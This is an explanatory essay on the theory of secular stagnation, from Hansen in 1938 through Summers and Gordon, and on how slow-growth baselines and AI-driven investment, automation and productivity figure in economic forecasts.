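# Secular Stagnation and the Slow-Growth Baseline in Forecasts of AI's Economic Effects

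## Hansen's 1938 thesis: too few reasons to invest

Secular stagnation is the claim that a rich economy can stay stuck in slow growth for decades. "Secular" means long-term. The American economist Alvin Hansen made the case in 1938, near the end of the Great Depression, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived it in 2013. Both blamed weak demand. The economist Robert Gordon blames slower innovation in his version.

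Hansen's Depression-era theory comes up in arguments about AI partly because forecasters need a baseline, the growth rate they assume would hold without further effects from AI, and decades of slow growth have given them a low one. It also comes up because Hansen thought a mature economy needs enormous new industries to absorb its savings, and AI looks like a candidate. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) notes that many people now compare AI with the railroad, electric power and the car. It is less clear whether AI absorbs much saving on balance. In the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more?*, the economist McKay points out that total US investment has not risen, possibly because data centers draw funds away from housing.

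AI could also weaken demand. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) models an economy in which firms replace well-paid workers, who then spend less, leaving too few buyers for abundant output. Chen presents this as a stress test, not a forecast. Hansen had a similar worry about a shortage of spending, but he thought it would begin with investment rather than wages.

### Some terms

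Aggregate demand is all spending by households, firms, governments and foreign buyers on an economy's newly produced goods and services. Potential output is what the economy can produce with its workers and capital normally employed. When aggregate demand falls short of potential output, workers and machines stand idle.

The neutral rate, also called the natural rate or r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate at which saving and investment balance at full employment. It falls if people want to save more or firms want to invest less. AI could push it either way. In *AI and monetary policy*, a speech for the European Central Bank, Philip Lane (2026) explained that confidence in future gains would raise investment and reduce saving, while people who feared losing their jobs would save more.

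Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of labor and capital combined, and economists use it as a rough measure of technical progress. Suppose a bakery buys a second oven and its bakers bake more loaves an hour. Labor productivity has gone up, but TFP has gone up by less, or not at all, because the bakery is also using more capital.

### The argument of the address

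Hansen had used the phrase "secular stagnation" as early as 1934, according to *Secular stagnation*, a history of the idea by Backhouse and Boianovsky (2016). It caught on only in 1938, when economists were trying to explain why the US recovery had collapsed the year before, well short of full employment. Hansen offered his explanation in Detroit on 28 December 1938, in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, published as *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (Hansen, 1939).

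In 1938, Hansen defined secular stagnation as "sick recoveries which die in their infancy and depressions which feed ...", leaving a core of persistent unemployment. His subject was unemployment, and he did not predict that technology would stop improving. An economy could stagnate in his sense while its output per worker rose.

In an economy at full employment, people spend most of their income on consumption and save the rest. For all the output to be sold, investment in things like houses, factories, machines and railways must equal that saving. If businesses want to invest less, unsold goods pile up and firms lay off workers. Income then falls until people save only as much as businesses are willing to invest, and nothing in this process returns the economy to full employment.

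Hansen doubted that lower interest rates would revive investment when firms had little reason to build. Following the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, he held that businesses invest when they expect a good profit, and that the interest rate mostly lags behind expected profits.

How much investment is enough? John Maynard Keynes had put numbers on this in a 1937 lecture that Hansen read closely. O'Rourke (2015), in *Economic Impossibilities for our Grandchildren?*, sets out the arithmetic. Let K be the stock of capital, Q annual output, n the growth rate of population and g the growth rate of output per person. If the ratio of capital to output stays constant, capital must grow as fast as output does, at the rate n + g. Therefore:

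net investment as a share of output = (n + g) × K/Q

Keynes took K/Q to be about 4 and believed that people saved 8 to 15 percent of output. For investment to match that saving, n + g had to be between 2 and 4 percent a year. With a stationary population, n is zero, so all of that growth must come from output per person. O'Rourke adds that the British capital ratio was probably closer to 2, which at 8 percent saving doubles the required growth rate from 2 percent to 4.

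Hansen's argument rests on a distinction between widening capital, where capital grows in proportion to output, and deepening it, where each unit of output takes more capital to produce. He cited estimates that capital grew by about 2 percent a year in England from 1875 to 1909 and by 4 percent a year in the United States from 1890 to 1922, roughly in line with output in both countries. So nearly all of the capital growth was widening, which requires output to grow.

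Population had supplied much of that growth. The United States added 16 million people in the 1920s. It was adding half that many in the 1930s, and forecasters expected it to add only a third of the 1920s figure in the 1940s. Hansen used nineteenth-century growth rates to estimate how much investment had depended on population. Output had grown by nearly 4 percent a year in the United States and about 3 percent in western Europe, while output per person had grown by about 1.5 percent in both. He attributed the rest to population growth. Since capital had kept pace with output, he concluded that in the second half of the century population growth accounted for about 60 percent of capital formation in the United States and about 40 percent in western Europe.

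These figures are rough, as Hansen acknowledged, but the direction of the effect is easier to defend. More people need more houses, and housing requires a lot of capital. Residential building made up a quarter of US net capital formation between 1923 and 1929. An older, stationary population may prefer personal services, which require very little capital.

Opportunities to invest in new territory were also running out. The American frontier had closed, and Hansen accepted the finding of a survey led by the geographer Isaiah Bowman that no important areas remained to settle. Lending abroad had once helped too, and by 1914 about a quarter of England's accumulated capital and a seventh of France's were in other countries. Hansen expected foreign investment to matter far less over the next fifty years. He guessed that population growth and new territory had together accounted for about half of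 nineteenth-century capital formation, though he could not cleanly separate their effects.

### Why it had to be a railroad

That left technology. Hansen wanted more and faster technical progress, and he thought it a serious error to treat it as a major cause of unemployment. But he did not think every invention would help. Some inventions save capital by letting a firm produce the same output with fewer or cheaper machines. These can raise productivity greatly without easing Hansen's problem, because they create no new use for savings.

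The railroad and the automobile each needed a vast amount of equipment of its own, and the automobile also led to a wave of public road building. Hansen saw no reason to think that such industries would stop appearing, but he did not count on the next one coming when it was needed, since growth had come in "gigantic leaps and bounds".

Investment in a great industry falls when the industry's growth slows, even if it stays large, because investment depends on how fast an industry is growing rather than on its size. Economists call this the accelerator. A railway whose traffic rises every year has to keep buying additional locomotives. Once traffic levels off, even at a record high, the railway buys only replacements, and the locomotive works loses much of its business. Hansen pointed out that Americans laid new track at about the same rate through the 1870s, 1880s and 1890s, and that this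 was not enough because track-laying itself had to keep growing. By the 1930s the automobile industry had reached the same stage, and he could see no new industry of equal size to follow it.

Hansen's remedy was more cautious than his diagnosis. He suggested cutting consumption taxes and investing public money in natural resources, in people and in shared facilities for health, recreation and culture. He also wanted more price competition, because he thought monopolies held back new machines until they had recovered the cost of the old ones. His rule of thumb for public spending assumed that full employment would take a national income of about $80 billion. The government should spend heavily to keep income from dropping below $60 or $65 billion, and start tapering off as it neared $70 billion. Beyond that point, he feared, further spending would raise wages and prices but add little real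 output. Hansen's name later became attached to permanent deficits, but in 1938 he proposed to start cutting back while income was still about an eighth below its full-employment level.

### War, babies and George Terborgh

The United States began to rearm in earnest in June 1940, and the economy moved quickly toward full employment. Many economists expected unemployment to return with peace, but Backhouse and Boianovsky quote Hansen in 1943 expecting a "genuine and fairly prolonged postwar boom". The boom came and lasted. Timothy Taylor notes on his blog, Conversable Economist, that unemployment stayed below 5 percent from March 1965 through June 1970. Hansen's demographic forecast, however, was wrong. O'Rourke shows that US population growth more than doubled after the war, although every reasonable projection of the 1930s had pointed down.

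The dispute over Hansen's thesis peaked around the end of the war, according to *Les débats sur la stagnation séculaire dans les années 1937-1950* (Dockès 2015). In 1945 a federation of trade associations in the industrial equipment business published *The Bogey of Economic Maturity* by George Terborgh, Hansen's best-known critic. As Backhouse and Boianovsky summarize his case, Terborgh argued that population growth had already slowed and the frontier had already closed by 1900, and no depression had followed. He added that slower population growth changes the mix of ages in a way that reduces saving, so less investment is needed. He also disputed the claim that inventions were increasingly capital-saving.

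The point about timing is a good one, because Hansen tended to count the absolute number of people added, which peaked in the 1920s. Keynes's formula uses the population growth rate, which had been falling for a long time. Hansen answered that cars and electrification kept investment up until 1929. But he thereby conceded that technology can make up for slow population growth, so his thesis depends on whether the 1930s were really short of new technology.

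Terborgh also disputed the railroad argument. Tyler Cowen, who reread the book for the blog Marginal Revolution in 2014, quotes him as finding no evidence that one great new industry does more for capital formation than ten small ones. On this view, capital formation depends on the total flow of new technology, not on how concentrated it is. An economy would then not need another railroad as long as enough modest inventions kept coming, though Terborgh's argument doesn't guarantee that they will.

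### Did the boom refute him?

Hansen did not think the postwar boom had refuted his thesis. In a 1946 reply to Terborgh, he said he had never argued that stagnation was unavoidable, only that full employment would take the right policy. In the 1950s he went further, saying the country had just run what he called a laboratory experiment. Government had grown enormously, stagnation had given way to sustained growth, and he found it absurd to suppose that the two were unrelated. When the economist William Fellner credited the boom to technical progress, Hansen answered that strong demand had probably sped up that progress as well.

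This view has some support. In *The Secular Stagnation of Productivity Growth*, Storm also says that Cold War military spending, suburban building and a more equal distribution of income helped make Hansen's fears obsolete. The boom also had some weak patches. In *A brief history of secular stagnation*, Backhouse and Boianovsky report that unemployment at successive business-cycle peaks rose from 2.5 percent in 1952 to 4 percent in 1957 and 5 percent in 1960. Advocates of the Kennedy tax cuts took this as a sign that the economy still needed deficits.

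But big government and the baby boom came at the same time. Hansen's theory implies that either one should have helped, so the postwar record cannot show that the spending was necessary. A defense that credits government for every good decade is also very hard to prove wrong. It differs somewhat from his position in 1938, when he expected public spending to lose its effectiveness well before full employment. The war looks like fairly direct evidence against that earlier claim.

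O'Rourke tried to test the mechanism separately from the forecast by checking whether unemployment was lower in long phases of British and American history when n + g was higher. In Britain it was, with a correlation of −0.8. In the United States the correlation was −0.78, but only after he left out the Great Depression. Both correlations rest on a handful of data points, and O'Rourke declines to draw causal conclusions from them. Leaving out the Depression is awkward for Hansen because it is the episode he set out to explain. As Gordon later stressed, American unemployment was terrible in the 1930s even though productivity was growing fast. Taylor explains the failed recovery more simply, arguing that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 1937 out of a misplaced fear of inflation.

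Hansen was wrong about population and probably wrong about the 1930s. The postwar decades did not cleanly test his more general claim that a rich economy may need a large government to keep everyone employed. The economic historian Robert Fogel, whom O'Rourke quotes, thought this had always been the real issue for the stagnationists.

Economists dropped the idea anyway. Backhouse and Boianovsky counted uses of the phrase in economics journals and found that they climbed until 1950 and then declined. Part of the reason was political, since the thesis seemed to call for a public debt that never stopped growing, and few Americans during the Cold War wanted to hear that free markets stagnate. But the two historians give most weight to a change in economic theory. By the 1970s the standard model described rational households planning over time in competitive markets. In the long run of such a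 model, the interest rate cannot fall below the rate at which people discount the future, which is positive. The model therefore ruled out what Summers would propose in 2013, a lasting shortage of investment so severe that the neutral rate turned negative.

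## Summers's 2013 revival: weak demand and low interest rates

On 8 November 2013, Larry Summers told a conference at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that Hansen's idea of secular stagnation might explain why rich economies had recovered so poorly from the 2008 financial crisis. He later published the talk as *Have we Entered an Age of Secular Stagnation?* (Summers 2015).

Summers started with the years before the crisis. In the mid-2000s money was easy, and households borrowed heavily and felt rich because house prices were inflated, which should have overheated the economy. But in the transcript extracts that the blog Fabius Maximus (2013) published, Summers noted that industry was not straining its capacity, unemployment was not especially low and inflation was subdued. He suggested that the neutral rate had fallen to minus 2 or minus 3 percent in the middle of the decade. If so,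 the economy needed a bubble just to reach ordinary levels of employment.

### Why minus 3 percent is a problem

The real interest rate is the market rate minus inflation. Central banks can hardly push market rates below zero, a floor that economists call the lower bound. With inflation at 2 percent, this gives:

lowest real rate = 0 − 2 = −2 percent

With inflation at the 2 percent target and the central bank's rate no lower than zero, the real rate cannot fall below minus 2 percent. If the neutral rate is minus 2 percent, the central bank can match it only by holding its own rate at zero indefinitely. If the neutral rate is minus 3 percent, the real rate is at least one point too high. If inflation falls to 1 percent, the real rate cannot fall below minus 1 percent, which is too high in both cases.

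Suppose an economy can produce 100 units of output. At a real interest rate of minus 3 percent, people want to save 15 units and firms want to invest 15, so everything sells. At minus 2 percent, people want to save 16 units and firms want to invest only 14, so two units go unsold and firms cut production. If people reduce their saving by half a unit for each unit of income they lose, output falls to 96, where saving is also 14, and can stay there indefinitely.

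Summers (2015), in *Demand Side Secular Stagnation*, argued that falling prices, which usually end a slump in textbook models, would make this one worse. They raise the real interest rate and increase the real burden on debtors, who tend to spend more of their income than creditors do.

### The evidence and the causes

In the same paper Summers observed that the US economy had grown by only 2.3 percent a year since the 2009 trough, even though it had started from a deep slump. The gap between actual and potential output had narrowed only because economists had lowered their estimates of potential. Summers (2016) charted these revisions in *Secular Stagnation and Monetary Policy*, using Congressional Budget Office figures. The revisions don't clearly support the weak-demand explanation, however, because slower technological progress would also have lowered the estimates.

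Interest rates are more direct evidence for Summers's view. Between his IMF talk and January 2015, US unemployment fell by 1.4 percentage points and growth picked up, which would normally raise interest rates. Instead, the ten-year rate fell by one percentage point. The real rate that bond prices implied for the period from five to ten years ahead fell from 1.8 percent to about 0.6 percent, so investors seemed to expect low rates to outlast the effects of the crisis. Rates had also been falling long before the crisis. The Federal Reserve's policy rate was just above 8 percent around 1990, about 3 percent in 1993 and effectively zero after 2008 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2023). Summers pointed out that the Fed usually cuts its rate by around 4 points in a recession, and markets did not expect the rate to reach 3 percent before 2020.

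Summers gave several reasons why firms wanted to invest less. One was slower population growth, which Hansen had also cited. Another was that capital goods had become cheaper, so a given project required less saving. He estimated that a Silicon Valley start-up that once needed $5 to $10 million now needed $500,000 to $1 million. Leading technology companies such as Apple and Google had more cash than they could find uses for.

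On the saving side, developing countries were building up foreign reserves, and new financial rules had increased the demand for safe assets. Rising inequality increased saving because richer people save a larger share of their income. Summers also mentioned that lower inflation makes saving more attractive at the same pre-tax real rate, because governments tax all nominal interest, including the part that only makes up for inflation. At a 30 percent tax rate, a saver who earns 2 percent above inflation keeps a real return of 0.2 percent if inflation is 4 percent, and 1.1 percent if inflation is 1 percent.

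Weak demand could also do lasting damage to supply. Firms that cannot sell their output invest less, and people who are out of work for years lose skills. Summers called this an inverse Say's Law, after the doctrine that supply creates its own demand: "Lack of demand creates lack of supply potential." If he is right, weak demand caused some of the slow growth in potential output that other economists attribute to technology.

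Summers's preferred remedy was public investment, which he thought would pay for itself when governments could borrow at close to zero. He had less faith in reforms that raise productivity, because if supply rises and demand does not, downward pressure on prices raises real interest rates and worsens the shortage of demand. He made this argument about European labor markets, but it also applies to any technology that raises output without raising spending.

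### Bernanke's objections

Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve until 2014, was on the panel at Summers's IMF talk. In *Why are interest rates so low, part 2* (Brookings Institution, 2015), he doubted that the neutral rate could stay negative for long, because there should always be something worth building when borrowing is free. He used an example from the economist Paul Samuelson. If borrowing were free forever, it would pay to level the Rocky Mountains to save the small amount of fuel that trains and cars burn climbing them.

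In *On Secular Stagnation*, his reply to Bernanke, Summers argued that whoever flattens the mountain may not collect the benefits, and that negative real rates clearly do occur. He cited research showing that US real rates were negative at least 30 percent of the time in the twentieth century. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because high inflation can make actual real rates negative, as in the 1970s, even when the economy doesn't need a negative rate to reach full employment. He gave a better example from Britain, where yields on fifty-year inflation-protected bonds had been below zero for long periods.

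Bernanke also questioned Summers's argument about bubbles. Drawing on work by Hamilton, Harris, Hatzius and West, he noted that the technology bubble came very late in the 1990s boom. In the 2000s, the housing bubble added to demand, but expensive oil and a trade deficit of about 6 percent of US output offset much of that increase. This explains why the bubble did not cause overheating, without assuming a deeply negative neutral rate.

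In *Why are interest rates so low, part 3*, Bernanke attributed the large US trade deficit to a global saving glut. China, other Asian economies and oil exporters were saving more than they invested at home and sending the surplus abroad, much of it to the United States. That pushed US interest rates down and the dollar up, and Americans bought more imports. Bernanke thought much of the glut came from government policy, especially the buildup of reserves after the Asian financial crisis of the 1990s, so governments could reverse it. He was somewhat encouraged that emerging economies' combined surplus had shrunk since 2006.

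Summers wished he had taken a global view from the start, and he came to regard secular stagnation and excess foreign saving as two descriptions of the same thing. The two explanations still differ on how long the problem should last, because countries can stop accumulating reserves within a few years, whereas slow population growth takes decades to reverse.

### Ramey and the full-employment economy of 2019

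By the time the economist Valerie Ramey took up the question, the United States had neither the idle workers nor the weak investment expected in an economy short of demand. Ramey (2020), in *Productivity Origins of "Secular Stagnation"*, pointed out that unemployment was 3.5 percent, compared with 16.6 percent when Hansen spoke, and that investment was 17.6 percent of GDP in 2019, slightly above its average since 1947. But potential output was growing slowly. Growth in GDP per person had halved, from 2.4 percent a year in 1947–1973 to 1.2 percent in 2000–2019, and Ramey, like Gordon, traced the problem to supply.

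Summers had already answered Gordon on this point in 2015. Prices usually rise when a supply problem shrinks a market, but they fall when weak demand shrinks it. Output had disappointed and inflation had fallen after 2008, so he inferred that demand was a large part of the problem. He added that slow potential growth would not remove the lower bound on interest rates.

That argument is reasonable for 2009 to 2015, but it does not explain 2019. The Fed's policy rate was then around 2 percent, so the lower bound was not holding output down, and almost everyone who wanted a job had one. Summers's defenders can reply that large budget deficits were propping up demand, and Ramey herself thought recent tax cuts had raised growth. The two sides' explanations also overlap, because slow productivity growth gives firms less reason to invest, which lowers the neutral rate.

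### Inflation and higher rates after 2021

The Fed's rate returned to the lower bound in the next recession, as Summers had warned, when the Fed cut it to near zero in March 2020. US inflation then rose to about 9 percent in mid-2022, and by the summer of 2023 the Fed had raised its rate above 5 percent. Demand was no longer too weak by the price test Summers had used against Gordon.

Summers later changed his mind. In March 2023 he debated Olivier Blanchard, a former IMF chief economist who had also taken the stagnation thesis seriously. According to Bloomberg's *Summers, Blanchard Spar Over Long-Run Level of Interest Rates* (2023), Summers predicted much higher average rates over the long run, while Blanchard hesitated to say where they would end up. Both thought rates were unlikely to return to their pre-pandemic lows. Summers told the Economic Club of New York (2024) that the neutral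 rate was higher than markets believed and that spending had become less sensitive to interest rates. Later that year, at the Council on Foreign Relations, he guessed that the neutral rate was 4.5 percent before subtracting inflation. With inflation at 2 percent, that is a real rate of 2.5 percent, about five points above the figure in his 2013 example.

In *Reflections on Secular Stagnation* (Summers 2015), Summers described secular stagnation as the great macroeconomic challenge of the next twenty years, but it faded after about six. In his reply to Bernanke, he said his fears would prove misplaced if growth took hold and interest rates returned to normal, which is broadly what happened.

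Interest rates have recovered further and sooner than Summers expected, so his forecast looks wrong, but his theory may still be right. Governments have been borrowing heavily, which should raise the neutral rate if the theory holds. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reported in June 2026 that advanced economies' budget deficits, leaving out interest payments and the effects of the business cycle, had averaged 1.9 percent of GDP since 2022, up from 1.1 percent over the previous two decades. One can therefore argue, as Hansen did after the war, that government spending ended the stagnation. Such spending, which was Summers's remedy, has also become more expensive. The BIS found that bond yields now exceed the growth rate of nominal GDP in many countries, so governments can no longer count on growth to keep their debts under control.

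### Could AI keep the neutral rate up?

AI has already reversed one item on Summers's list. The technology companies that could not find uses for their cash in 2015 are now among the world's biggest investors, and they are drawing on the global surplus of saving that they once added to. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts capital spending by the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. According to the BIS, this spending is outrunning the firms' earnings and free cash flow, and some are borrowing to pay for it.

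This should raise the neutral rate, other things equal. So should any lasting rise in productivity growth, because new capital then earns more and firms want more of it. But AI cannot have caused the initial rise in interest rates, which came in 2022, before the data-center boom. The effect so far may be small, because total US investment has not risen, as McKay points out.

The boom also may not last. Wachter and Wachter warn that the big spenders risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion. The BIS compares the boom with the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com years, when a real breakthrough attracted more capital than it could repay and a recession followed. A stagnationist would say that if the economy is running well only because investors are too hopeful about AI, it is in much the same position as in 2005, and the neutral rate could drop when they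 lose confidence.

In *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) models high valuations as rational but fragile. AI takes over work from people, so income moves from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of it. Their extra saving lowers the return investors require, which supports high share prices and rapid investment. These last only while investors keep believing in them. In this model, a shift of income toward savers does not cause a slump as long as investment absorbs what they save.

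### Models of an AI-caused demand shortfall

Other economists have modeled what happens when investment does not fill the gap, but their models describe outcomes that have not occurred. The BIS notes that AI has yet to displace workers on a large scale.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why firms might automate too much even if they can all see the danger. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings in wages, but those workers mostly shop elsewhere, so other firms bear most of the lost sales. More productive AI makes the problem worse because each firm hopes to take market share from its rivals by automating faster, but no firm gains share when they all do it.

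Chen puts numbers on a similar spiral in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*. Let s be the share of income that goes to labor, and c the fraction of labor income that workers spend. Chen assumes that owners of capital spend the fraction 1 − c, which gives:

consumption as a share of output = c × s + (1 − c) × (1 − s)

Chen sets c at 0.85 and s at 0.56, so consumption is about 54 percent of output. If the labor share falls by 10 points, consumption falls to about 47 percent. This squeezes firms' profit margins, so they automate further to cut costs, which lowers the labor share again. AI also creates new tasks for people, which counteracts this decline. The outcome depends mostly on which process is faster. If AI capability grows by 5 percent a year in Chen's model, new work roughly keeps pace. If it grows by 20 percent a year and the government does not respond, consumption is 5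 to 12 percent lower after a decade. By comparison, US consumption fell by 5 percent in the recession of 2007–2009.

Some of these assumptions are deliberately harsh. The formula assumes that owners of capital spend only 15 cents of each dollar, while the estimates Chen cites are 30 to 40 cents. At 35 cents, the same 10-point fall in the labor share lowers consumption by 5 points of output instead of 7. Chen also ran 2,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14 percent of runs demand fell short by more than 30 percent. That 14 percent depends on the parameter ranges Chen chose, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of a crisis.

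Chen's evidence that the spiral has begun is weak. Across 22 groups of occupations, wages grew more slowly from 2019 to 2023 in those more exposed to AI. But wages in the exposed occupations were already growing more slowly before 2019, and the additional slowdown is not statistically significant.

*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper from October, describes a slower process. A box in the BIS annual report, drawing on Rungcharoenkitkul's work, sets out the mechanism. Companies develop new AI because they expect to profit from it, and those profits depend at least partly on sales to consumers. As automation spreads, investment takes up more of output and workers have less to spend. The consumer market eventually becomes too small to reward further innovation, and automation stalls. Unlike in Chen's account, where firms cannot sell what they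 are able to make, potential output itself grows more slowly, which is close to Summers's inverse Say's Law.

The BIS matched the model's starting labor share and neutral rate to data and existing estimates. It then varied how much work AI can automate and how far innovation depends on consumer spending. This produced four scenarios, including one of explosive growth, in which annual growth is far above anything advanced economies have seen.

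| Scenario | Output growth | Labor share | Neutral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2 percent a year | Smaller fall than in a demand bottleneck, if any | Unchanged |
| Limited productivity boost | Permanently higher by a fixed margin | Smaller fall than in a demand bottleneck, if any | Rises |
| Explosive growth | Keeps accelerating | Falls toward zero | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below 2 percent | Falls, though less than under explosive growth | Rises, then drops below its starting level |

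The labor share falls most in the explosive scenario, yet there is no shortage of demand, so the loss of workers' income cannot cause stagnation by itself. The outcome depends on whether the returns to innovation rely on consumers. Growth continues if AI companies can earn enough by selling to other businesses that are investing. Nobody knows yet how far such sales can sustain growth. This is also hard to test early, because the neutral rate rises at first in the bottleneck scenario, as it does in the two good ones.

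Policy could prevent some of this. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which automation raises potential output but cuts workers' share of income, so demand may fall short. In their model, a central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates, although AI makes the short-run choice between inflation and employment harder. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, concludes from several models that the economy would shrink only under unrealistic assumptions. Imas still thinks displaced workers' lost spending could keep AI-driven growth toward the low end of current forecasts.

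How much a central bank can help by cutting interest rates depends on how far they are above the lower bound. If Summers's 2024 guess at the neutral rate is right and inflation stays at 2 percent, AI would have to lower the neutral rate by more than 4.5 percentage points before interest rates hit zero and the central bank could no longer offset weak demand by cutting them.

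## Gordon's supply-side version and the productivity record since 2019

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, agrees with Summers that the US economy has grown slowly, but he attributes the slow growth to the supply side. Summers argues that the economy produces less than it could, while Gordon argues that it produces roughly what it can and that its potential output is growing slowly.

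In *Secular Stagnation on the Supply Side*, Gordon (2015) called the 2015 economy a "mirror image" of the one Hansen saw in 1938. By his estimate, output in 1938 was about a quarter below potential, yet output per hour grew by 3.8 percent a year between 1937 and 1940. By the end of 2014, unemployment had fallen to 5.7 percent, close to what economists then considered normal, but output per hour had grown by less than 0.6 percent a year over the previous five years. That was about the slowest five-year growth on record, except for periods ending in the trough of a major recession.

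Gordon inferred the slowdown in potential output from GDP and unemployment. GDP grew by only 2.3 percent a year over those five years, yet unemployment fell from 10 percent. Since some of that growth came from putting idle workers back to work, he reasoned that potential output was growing more slowly than GDP. But the unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, and many had, partly because the economy was weak. Unemployment later fell to 3.5 percent without a surge in inflation, so the economy of 2014 probably had more slack than Gordon believed.

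The disagreement matters for policy because government spending can raise output to its potential but does much less after that. Gordon (2014), in *The turtle's progress*, called Summers's concern "almost obsolete" because the gap between actual and potential output was closing. But he thinks slow growth in potential output also weakens demand by discouraging investment. By 2013 net investment had dropped to 1 percent of the capital stock, less than a third of its average from 1950 to 2007.

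### Inventions that could happen only once

Gordon (2015) set out the longer record in the *American Economic Review*. The figures are in percent a year, rounded to one decimal place, and cover the whole economy, including government.

| Period | Output per hour | TFP | Hours worked | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–1950 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 1950–1972 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 1972–1996 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
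| 1996–2004 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 2004–2014 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Gordon traces the decades of fast growth to inventions of the late nineteenth century, chiefly electricity, the internal combustion engine, the telephone, chemical engineering and the control of infectious disease. Their benefits came slowly. The first power station opened in 1882, but electric machinery did not transform factories until the early 1920s. The United States had 4,000 motor vehicles in 1900 and 26.7 million in 1929. Most of the gains had arrived by about 1970. Computers then brought a new round of gains, but Gordon thinks it was smaller and largely over by 2004, when offices already had networked PCs and shops had barcode scanners.

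In his 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon argues that no later period can repeat the century from 1870 to 1970, because many of its improvements could happen only once, even if later inventors refined them. Between 1870 and 1940, American homes gained electricity, gas, telephones, running water and sewers. City travel went from horse-drawn streetcars at 5 miles an hour to electric subways at 40.

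This is convincing about past inventions, but it doesn't show how valuable future ones will be. Economists have been too pessimistic about new inventions before. In *Is Growth Getting Harder?* (Equitable Growth, 2013), the economist Brad DeLong recalls that Paul Krugman wrote of an "age of diminished expectations" in 1990, when output per worker had been growing by about 1 percent a year. Two years later growth rose to 2 percent and stayed there for a decade and a half. DeLong also suspected that the pessimists were mistaking failures of demand management for failures of innovation.

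Gordon has more direct evidence that the computer revolution was fading. The price of computers, adjusted for performance, fell by 14 percent a year at the end of the 1990s and hardly at all by 2014. The number of transistors on a chip was doubling every 14 months in 2000–01, but by 2009 doubling took eight years. The share of workers employed by firms no more than five years old also fell, from 19.2 percent in 1982 to 10.7 percent in 2011.

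Optimists often object that GDP leaves out free services such as Google and Wikipedia. Gordon answers that TFP slowed decades before those services existed, and that GDP has always missed a great deal. For example, the consumer price index left out cars until 1935, long after Henry Ford had cut the price of a Model T from $900 to $265.

### The headwinds

In *The turtle's progress*, Gordon also described four forces other than innovation that slow income growth, which he called "headwinds": demographics, education, inequality and government debt.

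The effect of demographics is the easiest to measure. Between 1972 and 1996, as women and young baby boomers entered the workforce, the share of people working or looking for work rose by 0.4 percent a year. From 2007 to 2014 it fell by 0.8 percent a year. That swing lowers annual growth in output per person by 1.2 percentage points, regardless of productivity growth. Gordon expected the share to keep falling at perhaps half the 2007–2014 rate as baby boomers retired.

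High school graduation rose from under 10 percent of young people in 1900 to 80 percent in 1970 and then stalled. Gordon cites an estimate by Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz that rising education once added 0.35 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Inequality and debt, by contrast, mainly reduce the share of output that most households keep, because top earners take more of it and a growing public debt eventually means higher taxes or lower benefits.

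Gordon starts from the growth of output per person between 1891 and 2007, which was 2.0 percent a year. He takes off 1.2 points for the four headwinds together and 0.6 for the productivity slowdown that began around 1972:

2.0 − 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.2 percent a year

That figure is Gordon's projection for growth in the after-tax income of the bottom 99 percent from 2007 to 2032. He projected 0.9 percent for output per person. Both projections assume that innovation will continue at its pace since 1972 without slowing further, and Gordon thought even that was generous.

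### A forecast that already includes AI

In 2015 Gordon predicted that output per hour would grow by slightly more than 1 percent a year over the next decade or two. He expected robots, 3-D printing and AI to supply that growth. A forecaster who uses Gordon's number as a baseline and adds all of AI's gains to it therefore counts some of those gains twice.

Gordon expected hours worked to grow by about 0.4 percent a year, which would bring growth in potential output to 1.5 percent, about half the rate of 1974–2004. Slower growth in hours accounts for 1.0 percentage point of the difference and slower productivity growth for 0.6. To restore the earlier growth rate, better technology would have to make up for slower growth in the number of people at work as well as slower productivity growth.

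Gordon thought the AI of 2015 was "nothing new", citing software that searches legal documents, reads medical scans or gives financial advice. In his view, companies used big data mostly for marketing, where one firm's gain is another's loss. He thought even driverless trucks would save less labor than people expected, because many drivers also unload the trucks and stack the shelves.

That picture of AI is out of date. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe models that complete longer and longer software tasks and appear to be speeding up research and development. But Gordon always judged technology by its effect on output per hour, and he saw no response in the productivity figures to the arrival of the smartphone in 2007 or the tablet in 2010.

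### The bet with Brynjolfsson

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, saw the same slowdown and expected it to end. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) calculated that US GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019 if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace. They compared the period to the late 1980s, when computers were spreading but had not yet raised measured productivity.

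Brynjolfsson bet Gordon that productivity in private nonfarm business would grow by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stakes are $400, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). Andrew McAfee recalls in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026) that Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s, so it would have to rise by more than 60 percent for Brynjolfsson to win.

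Productivity growth has picked up since 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 5 November, puts it at 2.2 percent a year since the fourth quarter of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. The average since 1947 is also 2.2 percent, so the pickup is a return to the postwar norm rather than a boom.

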